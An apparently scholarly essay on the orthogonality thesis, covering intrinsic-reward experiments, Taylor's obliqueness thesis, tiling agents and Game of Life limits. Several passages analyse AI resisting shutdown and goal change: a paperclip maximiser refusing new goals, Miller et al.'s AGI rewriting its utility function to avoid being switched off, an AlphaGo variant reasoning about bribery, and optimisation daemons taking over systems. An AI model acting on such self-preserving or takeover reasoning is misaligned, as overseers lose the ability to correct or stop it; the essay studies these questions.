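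The unbounded agent remembers which corridors it has searched since its last meal, so it can work out where the worm might be and doesn't need to like novelty. The novelty-seeking bird can't make that inference, but it still eats about 65 per cent as many worms as the unbounded agent. Novelty is one of the bird's final goals, not a means of finding worms, because nothing in its program connects the two.

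### Different limits, different goals

With another limit, the best goal is more like anxiety. In a third experiment, a dark room covers two squares that the bird can't tell apart. A bird with the designer's goal keeps going in and out on the same side, expecting to come out on the other, and eats 0.0138 worms per step. The best internal reward strongly punishes the bird for situations that its model predicts badly. A bird with this reward takes the long way round and eats 0.0895 worms per step, close to the 0.0903 of the best agent that avoids the room. With its weights rounded off, the same reward also worked well in a different world, where a giant fan blows the bird away from its food.

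The best internal reward can even reverse the designer's preferences. In an example from Sorg's thesis, the designer values a fish at 1 and a worm at 0.04. To catch a fish, the agent must pick up a worm and carry it to the water without eating it, and it needs about 12,000 steps to learn this. An agent that lives for 12,000 to 25,000 steps could learn to fish but wouldn't have time to benefit from it. Its best internal reward makes worms very attractive and fish very unpleasant. For lives of 26,000 steps or more, the best reward makes fish attractive and worms unpleasant, so that the agent doesn't eat its bait.

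The researchers built most of these worlds to expose a particular weakness in the agent, and chose rewards they expected to compensate for it. The results show that a different goal can help, but not how often. One test used a standard problem in which a jointed arm has to swing its tip above a line as quickly as possible. Rewarding the agent for height worked better than rewarding it for speed, except when its representation of the arm's position was too coarse for it to use the information about height.

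### Larger learning systems

Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018) later tried the idea on neural networks in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*. They trained agents on 15 Atari games using the game score plus an internal reward. The internal reward came from a second network, trained only to raise the game score. Adding it improved results in most games, but the comparison is somewhat biased in its favour because they tried many settings for the internal reward and plotted the best.

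Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design*, did something similar with language models. A small model proposed reward formulas that combined task success with scores for the early, middle and late steps of an attempt. It then learned from how well other models performed after training on each formula. On two types of household task that the models hadn't practised, those trained on success alone succeeded 29.7 per cent of the time. The rate was 56.3 per cent with a hand-designed reward and 65.0 per cent with the small model's best formula. On a test of competition mathematics the gain was much smaller, from 59.1 to 60.5 per cent.

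Rewarding novelty also helps language models, but designers limit the reward more strictly. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) describes a bonus for unusual reasoning that a model receives only when its answer is correct. With the bonus, the model solved 36 per cent of hard olympiad problems at least once in 32 attempts, up from 29 per cent. *CDE* (2025) caps its curiosity bonus at a fraction of the task reward, because a model could otherwise earn the bonus with surprising but bad answers. The bird's weight on novelty, by contrast, was nearly seven times its weight on eating.

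These systems are weaker evidence about goals than the bird is. The bird's program calculates its internal reward at every step and uses it to choose actions, so the reward is a goal the bird holds. A neural network is shaped by its reward during training, but the finished network need not represent that reward. The results therefore show only that designers often do better by training on something other than what they want.

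### Evolution as the designer

Singh and colleagues developed their framework with evolution in mind. Evolution selects for reproduction, so it resembles a designer whose score F counts descendants. But it has produced animals that want food and sex, most of which could not represent the goal of having descendants. They quote an explanation by the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels. An agent that fully understood how the world worked would leave the most descendants if it wanted as many as possible. No animal has that understanding, so animals that value intermediate things such as eating leave more descendants.

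Play may have a similar explanation. Singh and colleagues simulated agents that lived for 20,000 steps among boxes that contained food only in the second half. Out of 54,000 reward functions, the best one penalised a hungry agent less when a box was half open. The agent therefore spent the first half of its life opening boxes, and already knew how to get the food when it appeared.

Evolution alone wouldn't show that a perfect designer would also give an agent a goal different from the designer's own. Evolution searches haphazardly and may have missed some better animal that wanted descendants for their own sake. The simulations are more informative because the researchers searched the available rewards almost exhaustively. The mismatch between the bird's goal and the designer's comes from the bird's limits, and a cleverer designer choosing from the same rewards would have made the same choice.

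### What the planner's best agent wants

This creates a problem for step 4 of Armstrong's argument, where he concludes that the super-agent's best design is an agent with goal G. If the best design is like the bird, it will realise G while holding a different goal. Orseau and Ring also remark that the utility function need not appear anywhere inside the best agent.

Armstrong's conclusion still follows if having a goal means passing his behavioural test. The novelty-seeking bird eats thousands of worms wherever it starts, so by that test eating worms is one of its goals. But the orthogonality thesis is about *final* goals, and for Bostrom having one means something like holding it. To establish the thesis in Bostrom's sense, Armstrong could ask the super-agent for the best design among those that hold G. That design might be much less effective at achieving G than one that holds a different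 goal.

The results also bear on the strong form of the thesis, according to which wanting G for its own sake requires no more computation than achieving it for any other reason. Among the birds with limited foresight, those that wanted only worms sometimes needed two extra steps of planning. A designer who wanted the bird to deliver medicine to the ends of the corridors would face the same difficulty, so this doesn't make paperclips a worse goal than any other.

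The difference between realising a goal and holding it matters when conditions change. If worms began reappearing in the same place every time, a bird that wanted only worms would stay there and eat, but the novelty-seeking bird would presumably keep wandering off. Similarly, people who use contraception satisfy desires that evolution gave them without having children.

Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, tested a change of this kind. He gave learning agents drives, such as to see new views and pick things up, alongside a reward for completing their task. A search over 1,560 training runs found drives that helped the agents learn, even on a task that the search hadn't used. He then retrained agents with the same drives in a world with one extra action, which satisfied every drive at once. Their success rate, averaged over training, fell from 0.829 to 0.136, below that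 of agents with no drives. An agent that wanted only to complete the task would have gained nothing from the extra action.

An unbounded planner would avoid this mistake if it had counted worlds with such shortcuts among those the agent might face. It would then choose different drives, or an agent that held G. But the planner has no reason to protect G in situations it gives no weight to.

### Novelty as a means

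A defender of Armstrong's argument can reply that a sufficiently thoughtful agent could hold G and adopt the useful habits as a means to it. A bird that wanted only worms might notice that it finds more of them when it searches systematically. It would then behave like the novelty-seeking bird, but only as long as this got it more worms.

In *Strong Mitigation*, Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012) built agents that each have, roughly, two parts. One part keeps the designer's goal and tries out different internal rewards, and the other plans actions using the current reward. Both parts share limited computing time, so searching for a good reward leaves less time for planning.

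On a small grid with food at the ends of corridors, the two-part agent did better than an agent that spent all its time planning directly for the designer's goal when each had less than about 0.22 milliseconds per decision. With more time, the direct planner did better. In the board game Othello, which has about 10²⁸ possible positions, searching for a reward nearly doubled the time per move at the most demanding settings, but the two-part agent still won more games when both kinds of agent had equal time.

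The reply is therefore right that a bounded agent can hold its designer's goal and still benefit from simpler ones. But this requires resources that a bounded agent may not have. The two-part agent needs spare computation and a way to learn, within its lifetime, how well each internal reward serves G. It could do this in Othello because it played 30,000 games and saw the result of each. An animal can't observe how liking sugar affects its number of great-grandchildren in time to decide whether to like it. Learning by trial also means making mistakes. In Sorg's example, someone who tests whether a snake is dangerous may not survive to use the answer, so evolution has made people afraid of snakes in general. On the small grid, too, an agent that had the best internal reward from the start did better than any agent that had to look for one.

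The agent could instead try to work out the right habits by reasoning. To calculate exactly how much exploration is worthwhile, it would have to consider how every possible observation might change its beliefs, and plan for each case. Sorg notes that this is intractable in general, and proposes replacing the full calculation with a reward for visiting places the agent is uncertain about, which takes less computation. A bounded agent may therefore have the resources to follow a habit of exploring but not to do the reasoning that would justify it.

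The planner could do this reasoning in advance and store the conclusion in the agent with G. The agent would then know to seek novelty because this leads to worms. But storing G and checking habits against it takes memory and time, and in a grid that never changes, the agent would gain nothing from it. If memory were tight enough, the best design would leave G out. The planner has a reason to include G only if the agent will face situations that call for different habits and will have enough computing power to work out which habits serve G in each.

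## Whether goals and reasoning stay separate in a bounded agent

The novelty-seeking bird has a goal that makes up for its poor reasoning. If its reasoning improved, the goal would become a handicap. In a simpler picture of an intelligent agent, the goal and the reasoning are separate, so a designer can improve the reasoning, or change the goal from making paperclips to making staples, without affecting anything else.

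The orthogonality thesis requires only that an effective agent could exist for each goal, not that the agent's goal be separate from its reasoning. An agent that pursues paperclips could have that goal built into every part of its thinking. But the thesis is much easier to defend if goals and reasoning can be separated, because anyone who had one intelligent agent could then make others by changing its goal. Many arguments against the thesis only dispute that this separation is possible.

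### Questions of fact

David Hume complained that writers on morality slide from claims about what is the case to claims about what ought to be. Yudkowsky relies on a weaker point, that people can answer many questions of fact without deciding what is good. Whether the sun is shining doesn't depend on whether anyone ought to go outside. He argues that a paperclip maximiser needs to answer only questions of this kind, such as how many paperclips a plan would produce. If it dismantles people for their atoms, it never considers the value of human life, so it isn't disagreeing with them about it.

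Armstrong turns a similar idea into a design. Suppose someone builds an oracle, a superintelligent system that only answers questions about the world, and connects it to a human-level AI whose goal is to maximise paperclips. The AI generates possible actions, queries the oracle about the outcome of each, and takes the one that would produce the most paperclips. Together they form a superintelligent agent with the paperclip goal, although the oracle doesn't have that goal itself.

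If the AI can ask about a thousand plans, however, it gets only the best of the thousand that a human-level mind thought of. It would do better to ask the oracle directly for the best plan. That is still a question of fact, but an oracle with limited computation has to search for plans that make paperclips and decide which facts about steel are worth working out. It can do this without endorsing the goal, but it still has to use the goal to guide its reasoning.

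An agent also has a reason to keep its current goal. Yudkowsky imagines offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses it because he doesn't want people to die and can foresee that he would kill them if he took it. The same reasoning applies even if the goal isn't a good one. A paperclip maximiser would refuse to become kind, because a kind agent would make fewer paperclips.

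### The obliqueness thesis

In 2024 the researcher Jessica Taylor proposed the obliqueness thesis, which rejects two extremes. One is that final goals converge on a single point as intelligence increases, which she calls the diagonality thesis. The other is Yudkowsky's strong form of orthogonality. On her reading, this implies roughly that

length of the agent's program ≈ length of its intelligence + length of its goal + a constant

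so that no goal fits a given kind of intelligence better than another. Taylor thinks that greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values without giving all agents the same ones. She denies that agents divide neatly into beliefs, which reasoning corrects, and values, which reasoning leaves alone. Her arguments are informal, and she doesn't deny that something like a paperclip maximiser is possible.

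One of Taylor's arguments starts from the fact that no bounded agent can calculate expected utilities perfectly in a complex environment. Less intelligent agents therefore tend to have preferences that no utility function describes. Suppose an agent prefers staples to pins, pins to paperclips, and paperclips to staples. It will pay a penny for each swap, and after three swaps it has what it started with and is three pence poorer. A more intelligent agent would notice this and change its preferences. Taylor concludes that it is awkward to combine high intelligence with incoherent values, or low intelligence with perfectly coherent ones.

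A reader of Taylor's post replied that coherence is a weak requirement, since any utility function is compatible with any set of probabilities. An agent can coherently want as many paperclips as possible, or as many staples. The argument therefore rules out circular preferences, which are hardly goals in the relevant sense, but it does not rule out the paperclip maximiser. But Taylor is right that a defender can't just point to ideal utility maximisers, because the dispute is about agents that aren't ideal.

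Taylor points out that an animal whose brain is too simple for it to be social won't have a social animal's values. A comment on *Beliefs are chosen to serve goals*, a related post, argues that facts like this refute the orthogonality thesis, because some goals don't fit into a simple model of the world. Such facts do refute the claim that *every* level of intelligence can go with every goal, but they don't affect Armstrong's version, which is only about what kinds of highly intelligent agents can exist.

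### Trading beliefs for utilities

Taylor next argues mathematically that one can change an agent's beliefs and compensate by changing its utilities, so that the agent behaves exactly as before.

Suppose a paperclip factory has a batch of wire that may be sound or brittle, and its controller must choose a fast or slow setting. One controller assigns each kind of wire a probability of 1/2 and values every paperclip equally. Another assigns brittle wire twice the probability of sound wire, but values each paperclip half as much if the wire is brittle.

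| | Sound wire | Brittle wire | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Equal-odds controller: probability** | 1/2 | 1/2 | |
| Fast setting | 100 | 10 | 55 |
| Slow setting | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| **Pessimistic controller: probability** | 1/3 | 2/3 | |
| Fast setting | 100 | 5 | 36.7 |
| Slow setting | 50 | 25 | 33.3 |

Both choose the fast setting. If the pessimistic controller had valued all paperclips equally, it would have scored the fast setting at 40 and the slow one at 50, and chosen differently. In general, let k(w) be any positive number for each world w, and set

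P′(w) = k(w) · P(w) / Z and U′(w, o) = U(o) / k(w)

where P and U are the original probabilities and utilities, o is the outcome, and Z makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The factor k(w) cancels, so every action's expected score is its old score divided by Z. Here k is 1 for sound wire and 2 for brittle wire, and Z is 1.5, so each score falls by a third and the ranking stays the same. Further evidence doesn't separate the controllers, because it changes both sets of probabilities in proportion.

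Taylor reasons that intelligence clearly affects beliefs, so if beliefs and values are interchangeable in this way, it probably affects values too. She adds that Yudkowsky's own argument relies on swapping one for the other, because his example of aliens who offer payment replaces an odd desire with an odd belief.

The algebra is correct, but it concerns what an observer can infer from behaviour. Someone who opened up the pessimistic controller might find the probabilities in one file and the utilities in another, and could edit either. The two would be separable even though a different pair would produce the same behaviour. The argument shows that an observer can't tell from behaviour alone which goal an agent holds, but this doesn't prevent anyone from building an agent that holds a particular goal. Taylor herself considers this argument weaker than her argument from coherence.

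She also appeals to logical induction, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. It runs a betting market in which more and more programs trade on whether statements are true, and a theorem prover settles the bets. If no proof can settle a statement, different markets may end up giving it different probabilities. But the probability in each market still changes along the way, as the programs find relations between that statement and others. If some of the statements are about how much utility an outcome has, the agent's judgements of utility will shift in the same way.

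One reply is that this problem comes from the difficulty of the goal. If the points an outcome earns depend on an unsolved mathematical problem, people paid by the point would also have to guess, and would revise their guesses as they learned more. The strong form of the thesis allows for any difficulty that people paid to pursue the goal would also face.

Taylor's worry about "optimisation daemons" is harder to answer in this way. A system that searches through huge numbers of programs may find one that pursues its own aims and takes over the system, as a trader in the betting market might manipulate prices for its own ends. She takes this as a sign that simple ways of dividing an agent into beliefs and values stop working when it has enough computing power. A reader was confident that designers could build something like an immune system against such programs, but neither side has shown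 that it is right. Even the strong form survives if defences are possible but take a lot of resources, as long as they take the same amount for every goal.

### When learning changes the concepts

A goal has to refer to something. People describe paperclips in terms of everyday objects, but an agent that learns physics may come to describe the world as quantum fields, which contain no sharp line between a paperclip and a bent piece of wire. Taylor calls the list of things a theory recognises its *ontology*, and argues that more intelligent agents tend to adopt more realistic ontologies. The natural remedy is a translation φ that converts each state s in the new description into a state in the old one:

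U_new(s) = U_old(φ(s))

This works well if the new theory agrees with the old one and only adds detail, just as a map of a house that includes the furniture is easy to translate back into one that leaves it out. But if the house has more rooms than the old map shows, connected in different ways, any translation has to distort something. Taylor thinks real scientific changes, such as the replacement of Newton's mechanics by relativity, are more like the second case, and she knows of no satisfactory general method for translating a utility function from the old theory to the new one. She suggests that wanting paperclips is natural at around human intelligence and becomes less natural above it.

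*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* calls the extra work of this translation an "alignment tax". To take over its surroundings, a paperclip maximiser would have to learn physics, biology and strategy while keeping its concept of a paperclip intact each time its theories changed. Rivals with goals closer to basic physics could avoid the work of translation.

But an agent that makes paperclips for money has to do much of the same translation. If Yudkowsky's aliens pay only for real paperclips, a superintelligence that wants the payment must also work out which arrangements of quantum fields qualify. The translation therefore adds to C, the computation that anyone would need, as well as to F, the computation needed by an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake. The paid agent can ask the aliens about doubtful cases, while the agent that wants paperclips for their own sake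 has to settle them itself. Two equally intelligent paperclip maximisers might settle them differently and still both make large numbers of paperclips.

Another reader of Taylor's post thought the failure to find a general method of translation was weak evidence that none exists. That seems fair, since few people have looked. Even if there is no perfect method, an agent could count only the clear cases of paperclips. A more abstract goal, such as human freedom, may have far fewer clear cases, so changes in the agent's concepts could be a bigger threat to the goals people care about than to the goal of making paperclips.

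Taylor also observes that people who think hard about ethics often change their values, and that the human brain doesn't seem to have a separate component for values. This is good evidence that humans lack separate compartments for values and reasoning, but little evidence about every other possible agent. Taylor guesses that intelligence and values are about 3 degrees away from moving together completely, and a reader guessed 60, but she admits that it is unclear what the angle measures. Her arguments mostly concern how natural or common a combination of intelligence and values is, and someone who accepted all of them could still believe that a highly intelligent paperclip maximiser is possible.

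### Selection for intelligence

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* goes further than Taylor, following the philosopher Nick Land. It argues that intelligence is useful in every niche, so when agents compete and improve themselves, those that value intelligence for its own sake tend to win. It also cites human history, in which a desire to explore the next valley grew into a desire to map the radiation left over from the Big Bang. On this basis, it argues that an AI probably couldn't come to understand gravity and still want only paperclips.

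Readers disputed whether selection would favour intelligence. Ants are very successful without being clever, and small agents that copied themselves quickly might outcompete a few brilliant ones. Thinking also uses energy, so competition should remove any intelligence whose benefits don't justify the energy it uses. A defender replied that the cleverest species has nevertheless taken control of most of Earth's resources. Neither example settles what would happen among artificial agents, and developers could select for something other than intelligence. A comment on *Orthogonality is expensive*, a post on the same dispute, suggests that the surviving AIs might tend to be friendly if people deleted every AI that misbehaved and progress was slow enough.

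The post accepts that a paperclip maximiser might escape competition by defeating all its rivals early, but argues that it would still need intelligence to watch for threats, repair itself and control its descendants. However, an agent can need intelligence without wanting it for its own sake, just as a factory needs electricity only to make its products. The post also lists results that would count against its claim, including agents with narrow goals regularly beating agents that optimise for intelligence in complex environments. Listing these results is to the post's credit, and it shows that the claim is about likelihood, since no such result could show that an effective paperclip agent is impossible.

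### Philosophical ability

Wei Dai raised a potentially more serious objection in a comment on Armstrong's draft. An agent may be unable to improve itself beyond a certain level without "philosophical ability", a talent for solving confusing problems that are hard to state formally. This ability may also reliably lead an agent to decide that one particular goal is the right one, in which case every agent above that level would have the same goal. Dai argued that nobody knows enough about how philosophy works to rule this out.

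Armstrong answered that nobody knows enough to call it likely either, and that he was trying to show it was very unlikely, not impossible. He asked why the argument should sound better with "philosophical ability" than with "mathematical ability". Dai replied that improving how one makes decisions and choosing one's final goals both involve questions about what one *ought* to do. He said that humans use philosophical reasoning for both, while AI systems in 2012 used it for neither. He added that philosophers tend to avoid arbitrariness, so an ideal philosopher might reject every goal as arbitrary except pleasure and the avoidance of pain.

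Armstrong found the outline of a further argument in Dai's earlier post *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* (2010). The argument is that some methods of reasoning are objectively worse than others, so perhaps one is objectively best. Armstrong objected that some sets of mathematical axioms are worse than others because they contradict themselves, but this doesn't make any set the best. He added that all the philosophical progress he could see was about making better decisions *given* a goal. Still, he granted that the argument was a small piece of evidence.

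Another commenter pointed out that avoiding arbitrary beliefs helps an agent make paperclips, but giving up an arbitrary goal doesn't. An agent can also improve how it makes decisions to serve its existing goal. In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor puts a million pounds in a closed box only if it predicts that the agent will leave behind a second box containing a thousand. An agent that considers only what its choice will *cause* takes both boxes and usually finds the closed one empty. If it learns about the test before the prediction, it has a reason to turn itself into an agent that leaves the thousand, because it will end up richer. Dai thought this kind of fix was incomplete, since the new agent would still deal badly with others who lived before it changed.

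If people could build superintelligences only through self-improvement, Dai's possibility would refute Armstrong's claim about the ones they could build. It is less clear whether it would refute the claim that such agents can exist, because an unbounded planner could write the finished agent directly, including an excellent method of making decisions, and the agent would never have to improve itself. The objection rules out a superintelligent paperclip maximiser only if no agent can *operate* at that level without an ability that would change its goal. Dai gave a reason to take this seriously but didn't show that it is true.

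### Trusting a successor

Armstrong uses the same reasoning as the Gandhi pill to answer claims of convergence, which hold that all superintelligences end up with one of a few goals. An entity that wants paperclips and can build a superintelligence will try to give it the paperclip goal. If convergence is true, nearly every such attempt must fail, even when the builder knows about the danger and tries to avoid it. Armstrong admits that his argument is weaker against *incompleteness*, the claim that there are large categories of goals that no human-designed superintelligence could have.

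Gandhi knows exactly what the pill does, but a bounded agent may not know what an upgrade will do to its goal. It can therefore value its goal, reason correctly and still be likely to lose it. Suppose an upgrade would double a paperclip maximiser's output but has a 10 per cent chance of replacing its goal with one that produces no paperclips. On average, the upgrade multiplies output by 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so the agent should accept it. If it accepts ten such upgrades, its expected output is about 357 times higher, but the chance that its goal has survived is only 35 per cent.

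Some agents might refuse such gambles. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2026) challenges the common assumption that an AI would improve itself if it could, because greater ability is useful for almost any goal. Refusing would protect the agent's goal but could leave it less intelligent than it might have been.

To avoid this gamble, researchers have studied "tiling" agents, which build successors that share their goals. Such an agent might require a proof that everything its successor concludes will be true. But Gödel's work implies that a consistent set of rules for proving facts of arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so the agent couldn't approve a successor that used the same rules, let alone stronger ones. Later designs use probabilities as well as proofs. Among them, the doubly exponential designs that Yudkowsky cites can keep any utility function stable. This is some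 evidence that self-reflection doesn't favour particular goals, though only for agents with enormous resources.

Yudkowsky also reports a hypothesis from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, though he cautions that he may be misquoting it. The hypothesis is that only some tractable goals can remain stable when a powerful bounded system reflects on itself. As Yudkowsky presents it, Christiano gave this a significant probability, but less than even odds. One possible reason is that such a system has to retrain parts of itself, and can supervise the retraining properly only for goals that are direct functions of its sensory data. For example, it can check whether its camera shows a paperclip more easily than whether the paperclip exists. A goal of producing certain camera images might then survive, while a goal of producing paperclips or human welfare would not.

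This is a form of incompleteness, and unlike most of the other objections, it depends on the agent's limits, because an unbounded agent could check its retraining against the whole world. The hypothesis would refute the thesis for lasting agents if it held for every powerful bounded design. If it held only for systems that retrain themselves, it would restrict one way of making such agents, and a planner could choose a design that never retrained. Yudkowsky notes that the hypothesis, if true, would be bad for people, since the excluded goals might include all the friendly ones.

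### Changing a goal on purpose

Even an agent that foresees everything may have a reason to change its own goals. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes a paperclip maximiser that realises its programmers will probably switch it off. It could promise to look after them, but they would expect it to break the promise once it was powerful. It therefore changes its utility function to value paperclips and the programmers' wishes equally, expecting this to produce more paperclips than being switched off would. Later it also gives weight to humanity in general, and makes its code easier to read so that people can see the change is real. Because its goals have changed, it does not want to turn everyone into paperclips even when it gains the power to do so.

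A numerical example shows how this can benefit an agent. Suppose Alice's help is worth ten paperclips to an AI, and giving her the reward it promises would leave it three paperclips worse off. Once she has helped, the AI gains nothing by rewarding her, so she expects no reward and refuses to help. If the AI visibly changes itself so that breaking a promise feels as bad as losing five paperclips, Alice helps and gets her reward. The AI ends up seven paperclips better off by its original standard. A reputation for honesty could sometimes make its promise credible too, but Miller and colleagues point out that an agent able to rewrite itself has less to lose from a bad reputation, so others will trust it less.

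They give three conditions that account for most cases where an agent would change its utility function. The agent must expect the change to lead to a better outcome by its old utility function, it must care how others treat it, and those others must be able to observe its utility function at least partly. An agent far more powerful than everyone else has no such reason to change. Among many equally powerful agents that can barely survive, each might give up almost all of its original goal, until they all wanted nearly the same thing.

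Miller and colleagues also use "strong" and "weak" differently from Yudkowsky. Their strong thesis is that almost any intelligence and goal are compatible in *every* environment, and their weak thesis is that almost any pair is compatible in *some* environment. They claim counterexamples only to the strong thesis. Their paper doesn't challenge the existence of intelligent paperclip maximisers, but it does show that the reasoning behind the Gandhi pill, which usually leads an agent to keep its goal, can also lead it to give the goal up.

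### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, say that the usual argument that AI could destroy humanity is invalid because it uses "intelligence" in two senses. The argument combines the orthogonality thesis with the claim that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be beyond human control. They think that claim is about *general* intelligence, which includes the human ability to step back and reconsider what one is doing. The orthogonality thesis is about *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end. They accept both the thesis and the claim when each is read in its own sense.

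Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, the program that plays Go. To be dangerous, it would have to reason about things outside the game and realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. But defenders of the argument assume that it won't conclude that some things matter more than winning, or that it should avoid hurting people. Müller and Cannon consider this limit on its reasoning arbitrary. They think a system that can work out what is relevant to winning should also be able to see that reflecting on its goal is relevant.

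The line seems less arbitrary if we consider how the program would use each thought. It can't win when switched off, and this fact affects which moves lead to victory. The program could also understand that people think some things matter more than Go, and use this to predict their behaviour. Dung relies here on his distinction between reasoning about morality and wanting to act on it. He accepts that a superintelligence would probably be able to reconsider its goal, but argues that it might have no motive to change it, because pursuing a different goal would usually get it less of what it currently wants.

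People seem to revise their final goals, which counts against treating the two abilities as separate in humans. Dung suggests that human final goals may be basic drives that people don't revise, such as those for food and oxygen. That seems too narrow, because it leaves out much of what people value for its own sake, including friendship and justice. His other suggestion, that humans and AI systems may differ in this respect, is better, because the thesis requires only one kind of agent that doesn't revise its goal.

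Dung also considers an argument that, if it worked, would limit which agents could exist. Suppose that there are objective moral truths, that a superintelligence would know them, and that anyone who sincerely judges an action to be right is necessarily motivated to do it. Then every superintelligence would have some motivation to act morally. In a 2020 survey of specialists in the foundations of ethics, 65 per cent accepted or leaned towards objective moral truths, and 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards the link between judgement and motivation.

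Dung replies that the link is a claim about what counts as a sincere moral judgement. If a machine wrote flawless essays on why killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, philosophers who believe in the link would deny that it had ever sincerely judged killing to be wrong, not that such a machine was possible. Dung argues that to refute the thesis, a critic must show that an agent needs particular final goals to have or learn certain abilities. The novelty-seeking bird comes close to an example, but only for one very limited machine. Dung leaves open whether something similar holds for the wide range of abilities a superintelligence would need.

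### Values as a guide to what matters

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, published in August 2026, makes an argument of this kind. Evolution has given animals many internal tests that reject a bad action before it can kill them. An animal spits out a bitter berry without calculating how poison would affect its chances of having offspring. The paper calls such tests "vicarious selectors" because they stand in for natural selection. Together they direct the animal's attention, so its values are part of its intelligence.

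An agent without them would face what philosophers call the *frame problem*, the difficulty of telling which of countless facts and possibilities are relevant. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible 500-word answers, far too many to score one by one. A paperclip maximiser that tried to remove every obstacle would have to consider rust, termites, earthquakes, software bugs and nesting birds, and how the remedies might interfere with one another. The paper concludes that no physical computer could evaluate a realistic utility function over all these possibilities, and that separating values from intelligence would make any agent helpless.

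This is a strong argument against an agent that has only a utility function and exhaustive search. But exhaustive search is equally hopeless for every complex goal, including those of people who run paperclip factories. They manage because they have learned from experience what to ignore. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could use the same shortcuts, such as checking for rust before worrying about meteorites, and its designer could add thousands more suited to making paperclips. These shortcuts would be vicarious selectors, all chosen because they led to more paperclips.

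Such an agent's goal would be hard to replace. If a designer changed "paperclips" to "staples" in its utility function, many of its habits would still suit paperclips, and it would probably make staples badly until it had learned new ones. For a goal less like making paperclips, such as curing a disease, most of its shortcuts might be useless. A bounded agent's goal and its reasoning can therefore depend heavily on each other, even if, for each of the three goals, some agent pursues it well.

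## From a possible program to a physical machine

A program that pursues paperclips well can make them only when a machine runs it in a world whose physical laws allow paperclips. Armstrong's super-agent has to choose an agent that could exist in our world, so his conclusion depends on physics as well as on which programs exist. Some outcomes can't happen whatever an agent does, and some machines can't exist or can't work fast enough. Even when the outcome and the machine are both physically possible, someone still has to find the design.

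### Outcomes that nothing can cause

The mathematician John Conway's Game of Life (1970) is a toy world in which people have proved limits of this kind. It is an infinite grid of square cells, each live or dead. At every step, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours becomes live, a live cell with two or three live neighbours stays live, and every other cell dies or stays dead. It is one of the cellular automata in which Orseau and Ring imagined their agent with a "heart" to protect.

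Some patterns in Life have no predecessor, meaning that no arrangement of cells turns into them at the next step. They can exist only at the start, so mathematicians call a state that contains one a *Garden of Eden*. Such patterns exist because different patterns can turn into the same one. A five-by-five block of dead cells and the same block with one live cell in the middle look identical a step later, because the lone cell dies without affecting its neighbours. On a large enough area, so many patterns merge in this way that their successors can't include every possible pattern. The smallest known pattern without a predecessor, which Steven Eker found in 2016, fits in a rectangle of 8 by 12 cells.

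An agent in Life that wanted to produce Eker's pattern would fail, however intelligent it was. The goal takes 96 bits to write down, is easy to check and doesn't mention the agent's mind, so none of Armstrong's exceptions covers it. His thesis therefore needs another exception, for outcomes that the laws of nature rule out. Yudkowsky's version already has one, because a goal that nobody could achieve for any payment isn't tractable.

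Salo and Törmä (2022), in *What can oracles teach us about the ultimate fate of life?*, found that for every number n, some pattern can appear at step n but never afterwards. They also found a stable pattern that is present in all of its predecessors, so an agent could keep one in existence but could never make a new one. If Orseau and Ring's heart were such a pattern, the agent could protect it but never repair it. If the heart were Eker's pattern, every agent would lose it after one step, and none would score better than the pattern on its own.

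Two goals can also be achievable separately but not together. In *The Ultimate Fate of Life Is Not Shared*, Gan, Li and Zhu (2026) constructed a pattern and a copy of it turned through 90 degrees. Either can occur in a world with an arbitrarily long history, but the two can never occur in the same one, however far apart they are. The pattern can arise only from a past that contained a particular stripe of cells, four rows longer at each end for every four steps further back. The turned copy requires a similar stripe at right angles. Far enough back, the stripes cross and require different values for the same cell. With a shorter history, the proof rules out only a limited range of distances between the patterns, which grows in proportion to the length of the history.

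A bounded agent may be unable to tell whether its goal is one of these. Displaying a predecessor proves that a pattern has one. But *Structure and computability of preimages in the Game of Life* (Salo and Törmä, 2023) shows that an efficient method for recognising patterns without a predecessor could be used to solve every problem in NP efficiently. For patterns that repeat endlessly across the grid, no algorithm always gives the right answer. *Gardens of Eden in the Game of Life* (Salo and Törmä, 2019) proves that an algorithm does exist for a finite number of live cells on an otherwise empty grid. Some other cellular automata have no such algorithm even for this case.

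### Controlling a large region from a small one

In *Agency in Conway's Game of Life* (2021), Alex Flint asks how much of a world a small agent could control. He imagines a square grid 10³⁰ cells wide. A designer sets the cells in one corner, a square 10²⁰ cells wide that covers 10⁻²⁰ of the total area. The other cells start at random, and the designer can't see them. The challenge is to make the whole grid look like a smiley face after 10⁶⁰ steps.

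The designer can set the corner in 2^(10⁴⁰) ways, while the grid has 2^(10⁶⁰) possible states. For any given surroundings, each setting leads to only one final state, so almost all final states are unreachable. Flint therefore asks only that the final state be close to a simple target. Even that is impossible in some surroundings. Richard Kennaway pointed out that the opposite corner might contain the same pattern upside down, with nothing in between. The grid would then always look the same upside down, so it could not become a smiley face, which looks different upside down.

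Flint responded by requiring success in only 99 per cent of random surroundings. Rival agents should then be too rare to matter. A particular pattern of n cells has a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of appearing at a given place, so it can be expected to appear among 10⁶⁰ random cells only if n is below about 200, roughly the number in a square 14 cells wide. A rival agent would presumably need to be far larger.

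The main obstacle is debris. Random cells soon settle into a field of small stable or blinking patterns, which hobbyists call ash, and a single stray cell can wreck most machines in Life. When Flint wrote, nobody knew how a machine could clear the ash. Dave Greene later reported, in a comment on *Agency in Conway's Game of Life*, that progress over the following year had made clearing it look much more likely to be possible. A contributor to *Life inside the game of life*, a discussion on a hobbyists' forum, notes that if the machines copy themselves, their number will keep growing as long as clearing succeeds more than half the time.

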